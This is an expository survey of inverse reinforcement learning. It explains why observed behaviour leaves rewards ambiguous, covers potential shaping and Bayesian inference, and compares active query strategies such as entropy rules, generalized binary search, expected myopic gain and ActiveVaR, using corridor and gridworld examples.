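# Active queries and environment design for resolving reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

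## Why behaviour in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning method that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Given recorded behaviour, such as drivers merging onto a motorway, it produces a reward function, a set of numbers under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes uses ranging from predicting taxi drivers' routes to helicopter flight, where researchers inferred a pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on them.

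Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first formalised the problem and identified as a key issue that a large set of reward functions explains the same optimal behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind shrink that set only up to a point. A learner can also ask the expert about situations the demonstrations miss, or watch the expert in a different environment. Which of these helps depends on what one environment leaves ambiguous, and stating that precisely requires some formal definitions.

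### Decision problems, forwards and backwards

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the cars are and how fast they move), a set of actions (brake, accelerate), and transition rules, also called dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. The environment is everything in the process except the reward function.

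A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A delay of t steps multiplies a reward's value by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. This is why an agent with one goal takes the shortest path to it.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value in a state is the discounted total reward an agent can expect from following it from that state on. The Q-value of an action is the expected total if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value.

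Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from an optimal policy, or from a sample of the behaviour that policy produces. This reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding an optimal policy for a given reward. The observed agent is called the expert or demonstrator, and the one inferring the reward is called the learner.

Copying the expert's policy without inferring the reward may well be enough for an agent that will only ever work where the expert worked. But even a small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless, as Arora and Doshi point out, whereas a learner that has the reward can compute a new policy. Sometimes the reward is also what one wants to know. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitating the expert from understanding the expert's preferences, and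 only the second purpose requires the inferred preferences to be the true ones.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose there are N states and the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a column of N numbers. Let P_π be the N-by-N table of transition probabilities for an expert who follows policy π: the entry in row s and column s′ is the chance of moving from s to s′. Let P_a be the same table for an agent who takes action a everywhere. Write I for the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged. The policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

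(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where the inequality holds in each of the N rows separately.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, starts the derivation from the definition of an optimal action. The value V of a policy π satisfies V = R + γP_πV, which means that the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The entry in row s and column s′ of the inverse matrix is the expected number of times an expert who starts in s will be in s′, with later visits discounted. The reward R(s) is the same whatever the agent does in s, so actions differ only in the expected value of the next state. Row s of the condition therefore requires that the next state under π be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under a.

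The learner knows everything in this expression except R. Each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the reward functions that satisfy every inequality make up the feasible reward set. If two reward functions are in the set, so are their weighted averages and any positive multiple of either, so the set is a cone with its tip at zero.

The tip, R = 0, is an unhelpful solution. It makes the left side of the condition zero, which satisfies "≥ 0" for every policy in every environment. All actions are equally good when the reward is zero everywhere, so any behaviour is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward c, because every state then has the value c/(1 − γ) and no action can lead to a better one.

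Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward from the set with heuristics that favour one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They formulated this choice as a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. However, the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, and the expert's behaviour provides no evidence for the chosen reward over the others in the set.

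### What experiments can and cannot remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed shrinking the set of possible rewards instead, which required distinguishing the ambiguity that can be removed from the ambiguity that cannot. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition rules and discount.

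Multiplying a reward by a positive number gives an equivalent reward, because it only changes the units. Adding the same constant to every state's reward also gives an equivalent one. Amin and Singh prove that, when rewards depend on the state alone, equivalent rewards can differ only in these two ways. One can therefore rescale any non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two such rewards are equivalent exactly when their rescaled versions match. Differences that disappear after rescaling are called representational ambiguity. No experiment can remove them, and there seems to be no reason to try.

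Amin and Singh classify the zero reward as the same kind of ambiguity, though it differs slightly. An agent with zero reward is indifferent to what it does, so it may happen to act exactly like an agent with real preferences in any number of experiments. A learner that always recognised the indifferent agent would then misjudge the agent with preferences. Their definition of success therefore requires the learner to recover the true reward, up to scale and shift, only when that reward is not constant.

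All other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that the possible rewards imply the same behaviour in the environments seen so far but would imply different behaviour in some other environment. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a walled grid in which the expert always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either x is the only rewarding square, or another square y is also rewarding, but less so. If the walls are moved so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the expert goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding too.

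### A corridor with two goals

The same logic applies in a corridor, where the arithmetic is easier. Goal x lies at one end and goal y at the other, six steps apart, and reaching either one ends the episode. The expert can step left or right, and the discount is 0.9. The true reward at y is half the reward at x. The learner does not know this, but does know that the five cells in between give no reward.

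If we number the cells by their distance from y, cell 1 is one step from y and five from x. From there, the reward at x arrives four steps later than the reward at y, so it is discounted by a further factor of 0.9^4 = 0.656. The expert still walks to x, because 0.656 exceeds 0.5, and the learner concludes that the reward at y is less than 0.656 times the reward at x. In cell 2 the delay is two steps, so the choice of x gives a bound of 0.81. In cell 3 the goals are equally far away, so the bound is 1, and the last two cells give even weaker bounds.

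So the complete policy, an action for each of five cells, constrains the reward by only one inequality. The reward at y could be 0.65 times the reward at x, 0.1 times it, zero, or negative. Watching a thousand more walks to x would not narrow these possibilities.

If the corridor is ten steps long instead, goal x is nine steps from cell 1 and y is still one step away. The difference is eight steps, and 0.9^8 = 0.430 is less than 0.5, so this time the expert goes to y. From cell 2 the difference is six steps, and 0.9^6 = 0.531 is more than 0.5, so the expert goes to x. The expert's choices from these two neighbouring cells show that the ratio lies between 0.430 and 0.531.

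The rewards each corridor allows can be plotted on a plane, with the worth of x on one axis and the worth of y on the other. The short corridor allows everything below a line of slope 0.656, while the long one allows only a narrow wedge between the slopes 0.430 and 0.531. Both regions touch the origin, which is the zero reward, and extend outwards without limit because behaviour does not fix the units. The long corridor therefore reduces the experimental ambiguity but not the representational ambiguity.

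A corridor of nine steps would narrow the wedge further, to between 0.478 and 0.531. No corridor of this kind can narrow it more than that, because every bound it gives is a whole power of 0.9, and 0.5 lies between the sixth and seventh powers. To go further, the learner needs another sort of environment, such as one in which an action leads to x only with some chosen probability. Amin and Singh use such environments in a binary search over rewards.

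Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour when the process runs forever, but it can in this corridor, because the episode ends at a goal. Let x be worth 1 and add 1 to the reward of every step. Pacing back and forth forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while stepping onto x is worth 2 and ends the episode, so the expert would never step onto x.

### Potential shaping

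When rewards may depend on the action and the next state as well as on the state, there is more room to hide. The main family of invisible changes is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for terminal states. Then pay the agent the discounted potential of each state it enters and charge it the potential of each state it leaves:

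R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose one cell of the corridor has potential 1 and all others 0. An agent that walks through it gains 0.9 on entering and loses 1 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain. Along any path, the added rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which does not depend on the agent's actions. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and their order does not change. A constant shift is the special case where Φ equals k in every state, which changes each step's reward by (γ − 1)k.

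Whether potential shaping counts as representational or experimental ambiguity depends on what the reward may depend on. If it may depend on the next state, the shaping terms cancel under any transition rules, and only a change of discount can expose them. If the reward may depend only on state and action, γΦ(s′) has to be replaced by its average over next states, which uses the transition probabilities of one particular environment. In an environment with other dynamics, the altered reward is in general no longer a shaped version of the original, so observing the expert there can distinguish the two. If the reward may depend only on the state, few shapings survive in most environments, though the constant one does as long as no state is terminal. This is how Amin and Singh can be left with only scale and shift as ambiguities.

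Skalse and Abate prove that, for each of the standard models of expert behaviour, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learner watched the expert. This requires the model to be correct and, for a perfectly optimal expert, the policy to give some probability to every optimal action. If the transition rules or the discount change at all, some pair of rewards that fit the same behaviour will be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

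The proof for changed transition rules relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Adding 10 to the reward for landing in A and subtracting 10 from the reward for landing in B leaves the average unchanged. But if the action always leads to A in the new environment, the original and altered rewards for the action differ by 10. This is a worst case, and a learner with sensible expectations about rewards would often do better. The corridor shows a milder form of the problem without these offsetting changes. A learner who settles on y = 0.1 after the six-step corridor has a reward that fits every observation. In the ten-step corridor, an agent following that reward goes from cell 1 to x and earns a discounted 0.430 instead of 0.5.

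### Experts who do not always take the best action

So far the expert has been perfect. People are not, and most methods assume some form of noise. The Boltzmann-rational expert takes better actions more often:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the optimal Q-value under reward R, and the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how reliably the expert chooses optimal actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability that the expert chooses an optimal action approaches one.

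An expert who errs in this way is more informative than one who never does. A perfect expert's choices show only which action is better, whereas the frequency of a noisy expert's mistakes depends on how much better it is. Take the six-step corridor with x worth 1 and β = 10. If y is worth 0.5, the expert in cell 1 heads for x on 83% of visits. If y is worth 0.2, the figure is 99%. A learner who sees cell 1 often enough can tell these two values of y apart without changing the corridor. But the learner must be right about the form of the noise and must know β, since doubling every reward while halving β gives identical behaviour.

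The entropy-regularised expert maximises the discounted total of reward plus a bonus λH, where H is the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state (largest when all actions are equally likely) and λ sets the size of the bonus. Its policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational expert's, but uses different action values. The Boltzmann-rational expert evaluates actions as if all later choices would be perfect, while the entropy-regularised expert takes the randomness of those choices into account.

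For this expert the ambiguity has an exact formula. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised all rewards that lead to a given policy, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. Choose any function v that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes the observed policy π optimal with v as its value:

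r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The first term comes from behaviour. The other two are potential shaping with v in the role of the potential (and the sign reversed), and the learner has no information about v whatever. With a hundred states, perfect knowledge of the policy leaves a hundred numbers free.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond small tabular problems to a very general class of state and action spaces, including continuous ones, over a finite number of steps. When the starting distribution and dynamics are fixed, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under the expert's policy.

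Observing behaviour in a second environment can reduce this ambiguity. The formula depends on T, so a different T gives a second equation for the same reward, and a v that fits one environment may have no counterpart in the other. Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues expressed "sufficiently different" as a condition on the rank of a matrix.

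### Keeping track of what is still possible

A feasible set treats all its members alike, and a single slip by the expert can rule out the true reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning replaces the set with probabilities. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to start from a prior P(R), the learner's probabilities for the candidate rewards before seeing anything, and to treat each observed action as evidence. They assume that the expert is pursuing reward (not exploring) and follows a policy that does not change over time. The observations are then independent once the reward is given, and Bayes' rule yields the posterior over rewards:

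P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

D is the list of observed states and actions, each factor is the Boltzmann formula above, and "∝" means that the results are rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the learner in the corridor example considers only two candidates, y = 0.2 and y = 0.5, which are equally likely at first, with x = 1 and β = 10 as before. If the expert steps from cell 1 towards x in the six-step corridor, as both candidates predict, the probability of y = 0.2 rises from 50% to 54%. If the learner instead uses the ten-step corridor and sees the expert step from cell 1 to y, the probability of y = 0.5 rises from 50% to 88%.

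The prior matters more here than in many statistical problems because, when two rewards predict the same behaviour in an environment, no amount of data from that environment changes the odds between them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no expectations, one concentrated near zero when most states probably have negligible rewards, and one with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goals. They also prove that, when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's earlier heuristic is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under one such prior.

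A learner that must act before the ambiguity is resolved can use the average reward under its posterior. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy that is optimal for this average has the smallest expected loss. That policy can still differ from the expert's in another environment. Suppose a learner initially believes that y is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, then watches a perfect expert in the six-step corridor. This narrows the range to between 0 and 0.656, with an average of 0.328. In the ten-step corridor, an agent using that average goes from cell 1 to x, while the expert goes to y.

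The posterior also shows where the candidate rewards disagree, and so what to ask. The learner can ask which action the expert would take in a chosen state, ask for a whole demonstration from a chosen starting state, or choose an environment and watch the expert in it. In the six-step corridor, a learner who has only seen a perfect expert walk to x from cell 5 knows very little, but asking about cell 1 would tell it as much as seeing the full policy. A demonstration from cell 1 would give the same information and cover the other four cells on the way. After that, no question about this corridor can distinguish y = 0.2 from y = 0.5, so the learner has to build a longer corridor.

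## Asking for the expert's action in a chosen state

The smallest request a learner can make is for a single action: what would the expert do in this state? The learner chooses the state, the expert names an action, and Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new posterior over rewards. In a corridor of five cells one can see at a glance which cell to ask about. With hundreds of states the learner needs a selection rule, a score that it computes for every state before asking about the one that scores best. (Papers often call this an acquisition function.)

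*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) proposed the first rule for choosing which state to ask the expert about in inverse reinforcement learning. The learner is given the transition rules and a few demonstrated actions, and it models the expert as Boltzmann-rational.

### Where the candidate rewards disagree

It might seem natural to ask about the states whose rewards are most uncertain. But if a state offers only one action, the expert's choice there reveals nothing, however little the learner knows about the rewards. Lopes and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the expert's policy:

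1. Draw a sample of N rewards from the posterior, using a random walk through a grid of reward functions that visits probable ones more often.
2. For each sampled reward, solve the decision problem and record the probability π_i(a|s) that the resulting policy gives to each action in each state.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. For each state s and action a, let μ_sa(k) be the share of sampled rewards for which π_i(a|s) falls in interval k.
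4. Compute the mean entropy of each state, H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k), where |A| is the number of actions, and ask about the state where it is largest.
5. Add the answer to the demonstrations and return to step 1.

The entropy is zero when all the sampled rewards imply the same expert behaviour in a state. It is one bit when half of them imply one behaviour and half imply another.

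In the ten-step corridor with a perfect expert and x worth 1, the learner now gives equal probability to the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 for y. In cell 1 the expert goes to y if it is worth more than 0.430, and six candidates are. The thresholds in the next three cells are 0.531, 0.656 and 0.81, which five, three and two candidates exceed, respectively. From cell 5 onwards the expert goes to x under every candidate. The first four cells score 0.97, 1, 0.88 and 0.72 bits and the other five score 0, so the learner asks about cell 2.

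If y is really worth 0.45, the expert in cell 2 heads for x, which leaves the candidates from 0.05 to 0.45. These predict different actions only in cell 1. The learner asks about that cell, the expert steps onto y, and only 0.45 remains. A learner that picked cells at random would have a more than 50% chance of wasting its first question.

Step 2 takes the most computation because each sampled reward requires solving a whole decision problem. In a grid of 100 states, Lopes and colleagues needed around 12,000 samples. They also tried a shortcut that first climbs to a highly probable reward and then samples only near it, which required solving about 70 decision problems. The shortcut can go wrong if the posterior has several separate peaks, because it explores only one of them.

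Their simplest test, in 2009, had 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1 and a reward that peaked at 0.15. From six demonstrated actions near the two ends, the learner could infer only that the peak lay between −0.8 and 0.8. It then queried the expert's action at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly following the bisection method, and had the right policy after those four answers.

In a 15 × 15 grid where the only unknown was the position of a single goal, the rule matched the accuracy of random questions with about a third of the samples. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward, it had no apparent advantage. When there is one goal, the expert's action in one cell is evidence about the best action in many others. Independent rewards can produce any policy, so an action in one cell is almost no help in predicting the next. Choosing questions well therefore helps when the learner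 has prior knowledge of how states are related. Without that knowledge, it has to ask about nearly every state anyway.

A high entropy score can also lead the learner to the wrong state, as in an example from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025). The environment has two states with two actions each, and the Boltzmann constant β is 2. In state s₁, one action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the other is worth 1, so the learner already knows which to take. In state s₀, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner does not know which is better.

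In s₁ a Boltzmann-rational expert takes the better action with probability 0.9997 if it is worth 5 and 0.999994 if it is worth 7. These two policies are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. In s₀ the actions are equally good with probability 0.82, and each beats the other with probability 0.09. The expert therefore takes the first action with probability 0.5, 0.88 or 0.12, and the entropy is 0.860 bits. The rule therefore selects s₁, where no answer can change what the learner should do. Even a learner interested only in the reward would gain almost nothing there. The expert errs about once in 3,000 choices if the better action is worth 5 and about once in 160,000 if it is worth 7, so telling the two values apart would take thousands of answers.

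The counterexample applies to entropy over exact probabilities, but the 2009 rule first sorts the probabilities into intervals. Unless there are thousands of intervals, 0.9997 and 0.999994 fall into the same one, so the score of s₁ is zero and the learner correctly asks about s₀. This result depends on the values in the example. If the better action in s₁ were worth 1.2 or 2, the expert would take it 60% or 88% of the time, and with ten intervals the score would again be 1 bit.

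A safer remedy is to compute the entropy over optimal policies instead of Boltzmann policies, as *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) did when testing the rule. A state where every candidate reward has the same best action then always scores zero.

### A bound on the number of questions

The entropy rule had no guarantee about how many questions a learner would need. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) gives one for a closely related rule. It adapts generalized binary search, Nowak's method for finding the right hypothesis in a finite list by asking questions that split the list as evenly as possible.

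Each hypothesis h in their list H is the optimal policy for one candidate reward. Let h(s, a) be +1 if action a is optimal in state s under that candidate and −1 if it is not, and let p(h) be the candidate's current probability. The score of a state is

W(s) = max_a Σ_h p(h) h(s, a).

If every candidate has a single best action in each state, W is twice the probability of the most probable action, minus one. It equals 1 when all candidates have the same best action and 0 when two actions each have probability 0.5. The learner asks about the state where W is smallest. In the ten-step corridor, the first four cells have W values of 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the learner asks about cell 2 first, as it would under the entropy rule.

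A good question can exist even when W is high in every state. Suppose all candidates but one recommend the same action in state A as in state B, but the most popular action differs between the two states. The remaining candidate must then have a high probability, so it is worth testing, and the learner asks about one of the two states, chosen at random with equal probability.

The theorem needs this trick to be available throughout. One must be able to get from any state to any other through a chain of states in which only one candidate changes its recommendation at each link. Under this condition, and provided that the learner overestimates how often the expert errs, the probability that the learner's best guess is wrong after t questions is at most |H|(1 − λ)^t. To bring it down to δ, it is therefore enough to ask

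t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ)

questions. The length of the list appears only inside a logarithm, as one would hope for in a binary search.

How good the bound is depends on λ, which is ε × min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4}. The quantity c* describes how evenly questions can divide the candidates. It reaches 1, which makes λ zero, if some candidate recommends the same action in every state. The quantity ε describes the noise. If the expert gives the best action with probability g and each wrong action with probability b, and the learner assumes ĝ and b̂ instead, then ε is the smallest value over all states of

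(ĝ − b̂)(g/ĝ − b/b̂).

When the expert chooses correctly between two actions 90% of the time and the learner assumes 80%, ε is 0.375. If c* is at most one half, λ is about 0.094, and 99 questions are enough to pick the right policy out of 500 with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of candidates to 1,000 would add seven or eight questions.

A learner that assumes the correct value of 90% gets no guarantee, because the second bracket becomes zero. This must be an artefact of the proof, since knowing the expert's error rate can hardly make the search harder. Still, the theorem does not cover Melo and Lopes's tests, in which the learner knew the error rate exactly. The test environments also had several optimal actions in some states. For such cases, Melo and Lopes lower the target to finding one optimal action per state, or suggest asking the expert yes-or-no questions about a particular action,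 to which Nowak's original results apply.

The corridor shows how conservative the bound is. Its ten candidate rewards produce only five different policies, and at most one policy changes its action between any two neighbouring cells, so the chain condition holds. But the candidates below 0.43 all produce the policy that goes to x from every cell. This sets c* to 1 and makes the bound vacuous, although two or three questions to a perfect expert are always enough to identify the policy.

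The rule needed few questions in the 2013 tests, which gave the learner 500 candidate rewards, always including the true one, and an expert who was right 90% of the time. In a driving simulation with 16,875 states, the learner identified the correct candidate after about 10 questions. In a 900-cell maze with rooms that trap the agent, it took about 20. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze took more questions because only the goal carried a reward, so many candidates led to similar policies over large parts of the maze. Imitation query-by-committee, an entropy rule that Judah and colleagues proposed in 2011, did about as well in these environments but fell behind in random environments with more actions per state.

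Searching a short list that is sure to contain the true reward is much easier than learning from a real expert would be. A learner that allows every possible reward has |A| to the power |S| policies to consider, where |S| is the number of states. The chain condition then fails, and no choice of questions can make up for this. The logarithm of the number of policies is |S| log |A|, and one answer supplies at most log |A|, so the learner needs at least as many answers as there are states, as with the 10 × 10 grid of 2009.

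### What an answer is worth to the agent

Disagreement between candidates is a poor way to choose questions when some mistakes matter more than others. The agent may never reach the state it is most uncertain about, or may lose little reward by acting wrongly there. Cohn and colleagues therefore score a question by how much the agent can expect to gain from the answer, which they call expected myopic gain.

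For each possible answer a, the learner works out what its average reward R̄_a would be after hearing it, and which policy π_a would be optimal for that average. It then compares π_a with its present policy π, from the state where the agent is now:

EMG(s) = Σ_a P(a|s) [V(π_a, R̄_a) − V(π, R̄_a)].

Here P(a|s) is the probability of the answer under the current posterior, and V(π, R) is the value of policy π under reward R. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the highest expected value, so the learner can work with averages.

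Suppose the agent stands in cell 1 of the ten-step corridor, with the same ten candidates as before. The average value of y is 0.5, and the distant x is worth only 0.430 from there, so the agent would currently step onto y. If the learner asks about cell 1, the expert has a 60% chance of going to y, which changes nothing, and a 40% chance of going to x. In the second case, the average for y drops to 0.2, and the agent gains 0.230 by switching to x. The question is therefore worth 0.092. A question about cell 2 has a 50% chance of gaining 0.180, so it is worth 0.090. The learner asks about cell 1 because its value is slightly higher, even though the candidates are more evenly divided over cell 2. If the agent starts in cell 9, next to x, every question has zero value.

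No other rule has a higher expected gain for a single question. The rule is called "myopic" because this guarantee does not extend to a series of questions, where two answers may be valuable together even if neither is worth much alone.

Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain with the entropy rule in 2011, using a simulated expert and 2,500 candidate rewards. The environment was a 21 × 21 grid with two reward-emitting regions, each of which could be good or bad, and the agent always started in the same corner. Expected myopic gain did best on the first question at all four discount factors tested. With a discount of 0.2, where only the cells near the start matter, the entropy rule did no better than random questions. At 0.99, the entropy rule overtook expected myopic gain on the fourth and fifth questions. At 0.999, expected myopic gain was ahead again, because the agent would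 spend nearly all its time near the goal and the learner concentrated its questions there.

The drawback of expected myopic gain is that the learner has to compute a new policy for every possible answer to every question. In a driving simulation, scoring one question took about 200 times as long as under the entropy rule. When the learner had less than about three seconds to choose from a large random set of questions, it found a better one with the entropy rule because it could score more of them. Cohn and colleagues then combined the two rules. They ranked 16 random questions with the entropy rule, then evaluated them by expected myopic gain from the top of the ranking until time ran out. For a single question, the combination did at least as well as either rule alone at every time limit.

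Melo and Lopes later found that expected myopic gain performed slightly worse than their own rule in random environments with ten states. The environments had no particular structure, which probably removed much of the benefit of knowing where the agent would go.

### Where the loss could be large

One version of Melo and Lopes's algorithm stops once the learner is confident of at least one optimal action in every state. That test doesn't measure how much value the agent could still lose through a mistake. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) proposed ActiveVaR, a method in which the learner stops only when the possible loss is small. It measures this loss as regret, the value an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best policy for the true reward.

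The learner samples rewards from the posterior, takes the most probable one and computes the optimal policy π for it. For every state s and every sampled reward R it then calculates the regret

Z(s, R) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s),

where V*_R is the value of the best policy for R and V^π_R the value of π under the same reward. Each state now has a whole list of possible regrets. The learner sorts the list and reads off a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of the entries do not exceed. In finance this is the value at risk, which gives the algorithm its name. The learner asks the expert about the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops once the value at risk is below a chosen safety threshold in every state.

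Dividing each regret by V*_R(s) lets the threshold be a percentage. A threshold of 5% means that, with high confidence, the learner's policy earns within 5% of the best possible return. The sorted samples also provide a confidence bound on the quantile, which accounts for the limited sample size. Unlike the theorem of Melo and Lopes, this guarantee applies to the policy at the moment of stopping and does not limit how many questions the learner asks before then. It also depends on the posterior, so the real regret may exceed the bound if the learner assumes the wrong Boltzmann constant or a prior that excludes the true reward.

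Brown and colleagues illustrate ActiveVaR's advantage over the entropy rule with a small grid of coloured cells. After one demonstration and one question, the entropy rule selects a second cell next to a blue one because the expert's action there is uncertain. But the agent cannot avoid blue cells from that side of the grid. ActiveVaR instead selects a cell next to a yellow one, where the agent has a real choice.

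In their 8 × 8 grids with 48 random features, regret fell faster with ActiveVaR than with the entropy rule or random questions. The margin over random questions depends on how rare the informative states are. In a grid with a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest value at risk, measured as the distance between its own placement and the right one. Over 100 trials, it made smaller errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements, and the 95% value at risk stayed above the actual worst error.

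Regret at a state has a weakness: it includes mistakes the agent would make later. Bajgar and colleagues show the consequences in another environment with two states. Both actions in s₀ lead to s₁, but one gives a reward of 2 and the other −2. In s₁, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and then the episode ends. The learner knows all of this except which action in each state gives the positive reward.

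A wrong choice in s₁ loses the agent 20. An agent that starts in s₀ can lose 4 on its first choice and 20, discounted by γ, on its second. Each combination of right and wrong choices has a probability of one quarter, so the 0.9 quantile is the worst case, which is 4 + 20γ for s₀ and 20 for s₁. ActiveVaR therefore selects s₀ whenever γ is greater than 0.8. At γ = 0.9, with either state equally likely as the start, the expected regret is 10.5. A reliable answer about s₀ lowers it to 9.5, while one about s₁ would lower it to 1.

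In this environment, the mistake delays the question about s₁ by one query. More states like s₀ can lengthen the delay. For example, if another state with a choice between +2 and −2 comes before s₀, the learner asks about both before it asks about s₁, where the choice matters most. Expected myopic gain avoids this delay because, for an agent in s₀, it assigns a value of 9 to the answer about s₁ and 2 to the answer about s₀. The entropy rule and binary search do not distinguish between the two states, because the learner considers two actions equally likely in each.

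The obvious fix is to count only the loss from the choice made in that state, which is 4 in s₀ and 20 in s₁. Bajgar and colleagues call this the immediate regret and base their own selection rule, PAC-EIG, on it. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and it roughly matched their rules in one of their two gridworld settings with single-action questions.

### What a complete set of answers leaves open

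If the expert never errs and the learner has asked about every state, the learner knows the whole policy, and asking again would only produce the same actions. Lopes and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start. They separate uncertainty about the policy, which questions can remove, from ambiguity among the rewards in Ng and Russell's feasible set, which remains even when the policy is fully known.

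If two candidate rewards have the same optimal policy, Melo and Lopes discard one and add its probability to the other. Their bound is therefore on the number of questions needed to find the optimal policy, and the reward the learner ends up with is just one of those consistent with that policy.

Suppose y is worth 0.25 in the ten-step corridor. The expert goes to x from both cell 2 and cell 1, which rules out every candidate above 0.43. The values 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 remain possible, and under each of them the expert goes to x from all nine cells. The entropy is zero everywhere, no answer has any expected gain, and W is 1. The value at risk is also zero, so ActiveVaR stops and certifies the policy. The certificate is correct for an agent that stays in this corridor.

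It does not carry over to a corridor of twenty steps, where an agent that values y at 0.05 and one that values it at 0.25 choose different actions in cell 1.

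## Asking for a whole demonstration from a chosen starting point

If the learner chooses a starting state and the expert demonstrates from there, a single request yields an action for every state along the way, rather than the one action that a question about a single state yields. The learner controls only the first state, because the expert's choices and the transition rules determine the rest. A rule for choosing the starting state therefore has to predict the whole path from each possible start.

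### Why people would rather demonstrate

A simulated expert can name an action in any state, but people find this harder. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum note that users are not used to picking the best action in a single state without its context. Bajgar and colleagues argue that someone teaching a car to drive would find it more natural to drive a stretch in simulation than to label many separate moments.

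Part of the problem is that experts may get poor feedback on their actions. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) examines this in DAgger, which trains a policy to copy an expert by collecting the expert's actions in states that the half-trained policy visits. If a car follows its own policy while recording a driver's steering, the driver never sees what that steering would have done. If control passes between them at random, the driver perceives a lag and may start to drive differently. Kelly and colleagues instead let the driver take over when the car seemed unsafe and keep control until it had recovered. In a simulated task of weaving between stationary cars, their policies improved faster and more steadily than DAgger's for the same number of recorded actions.

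In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) measured how far people's labels depart from their own actions. Ten participants taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. They first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more, and separately labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts while watching them on video at half speed. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on labels.

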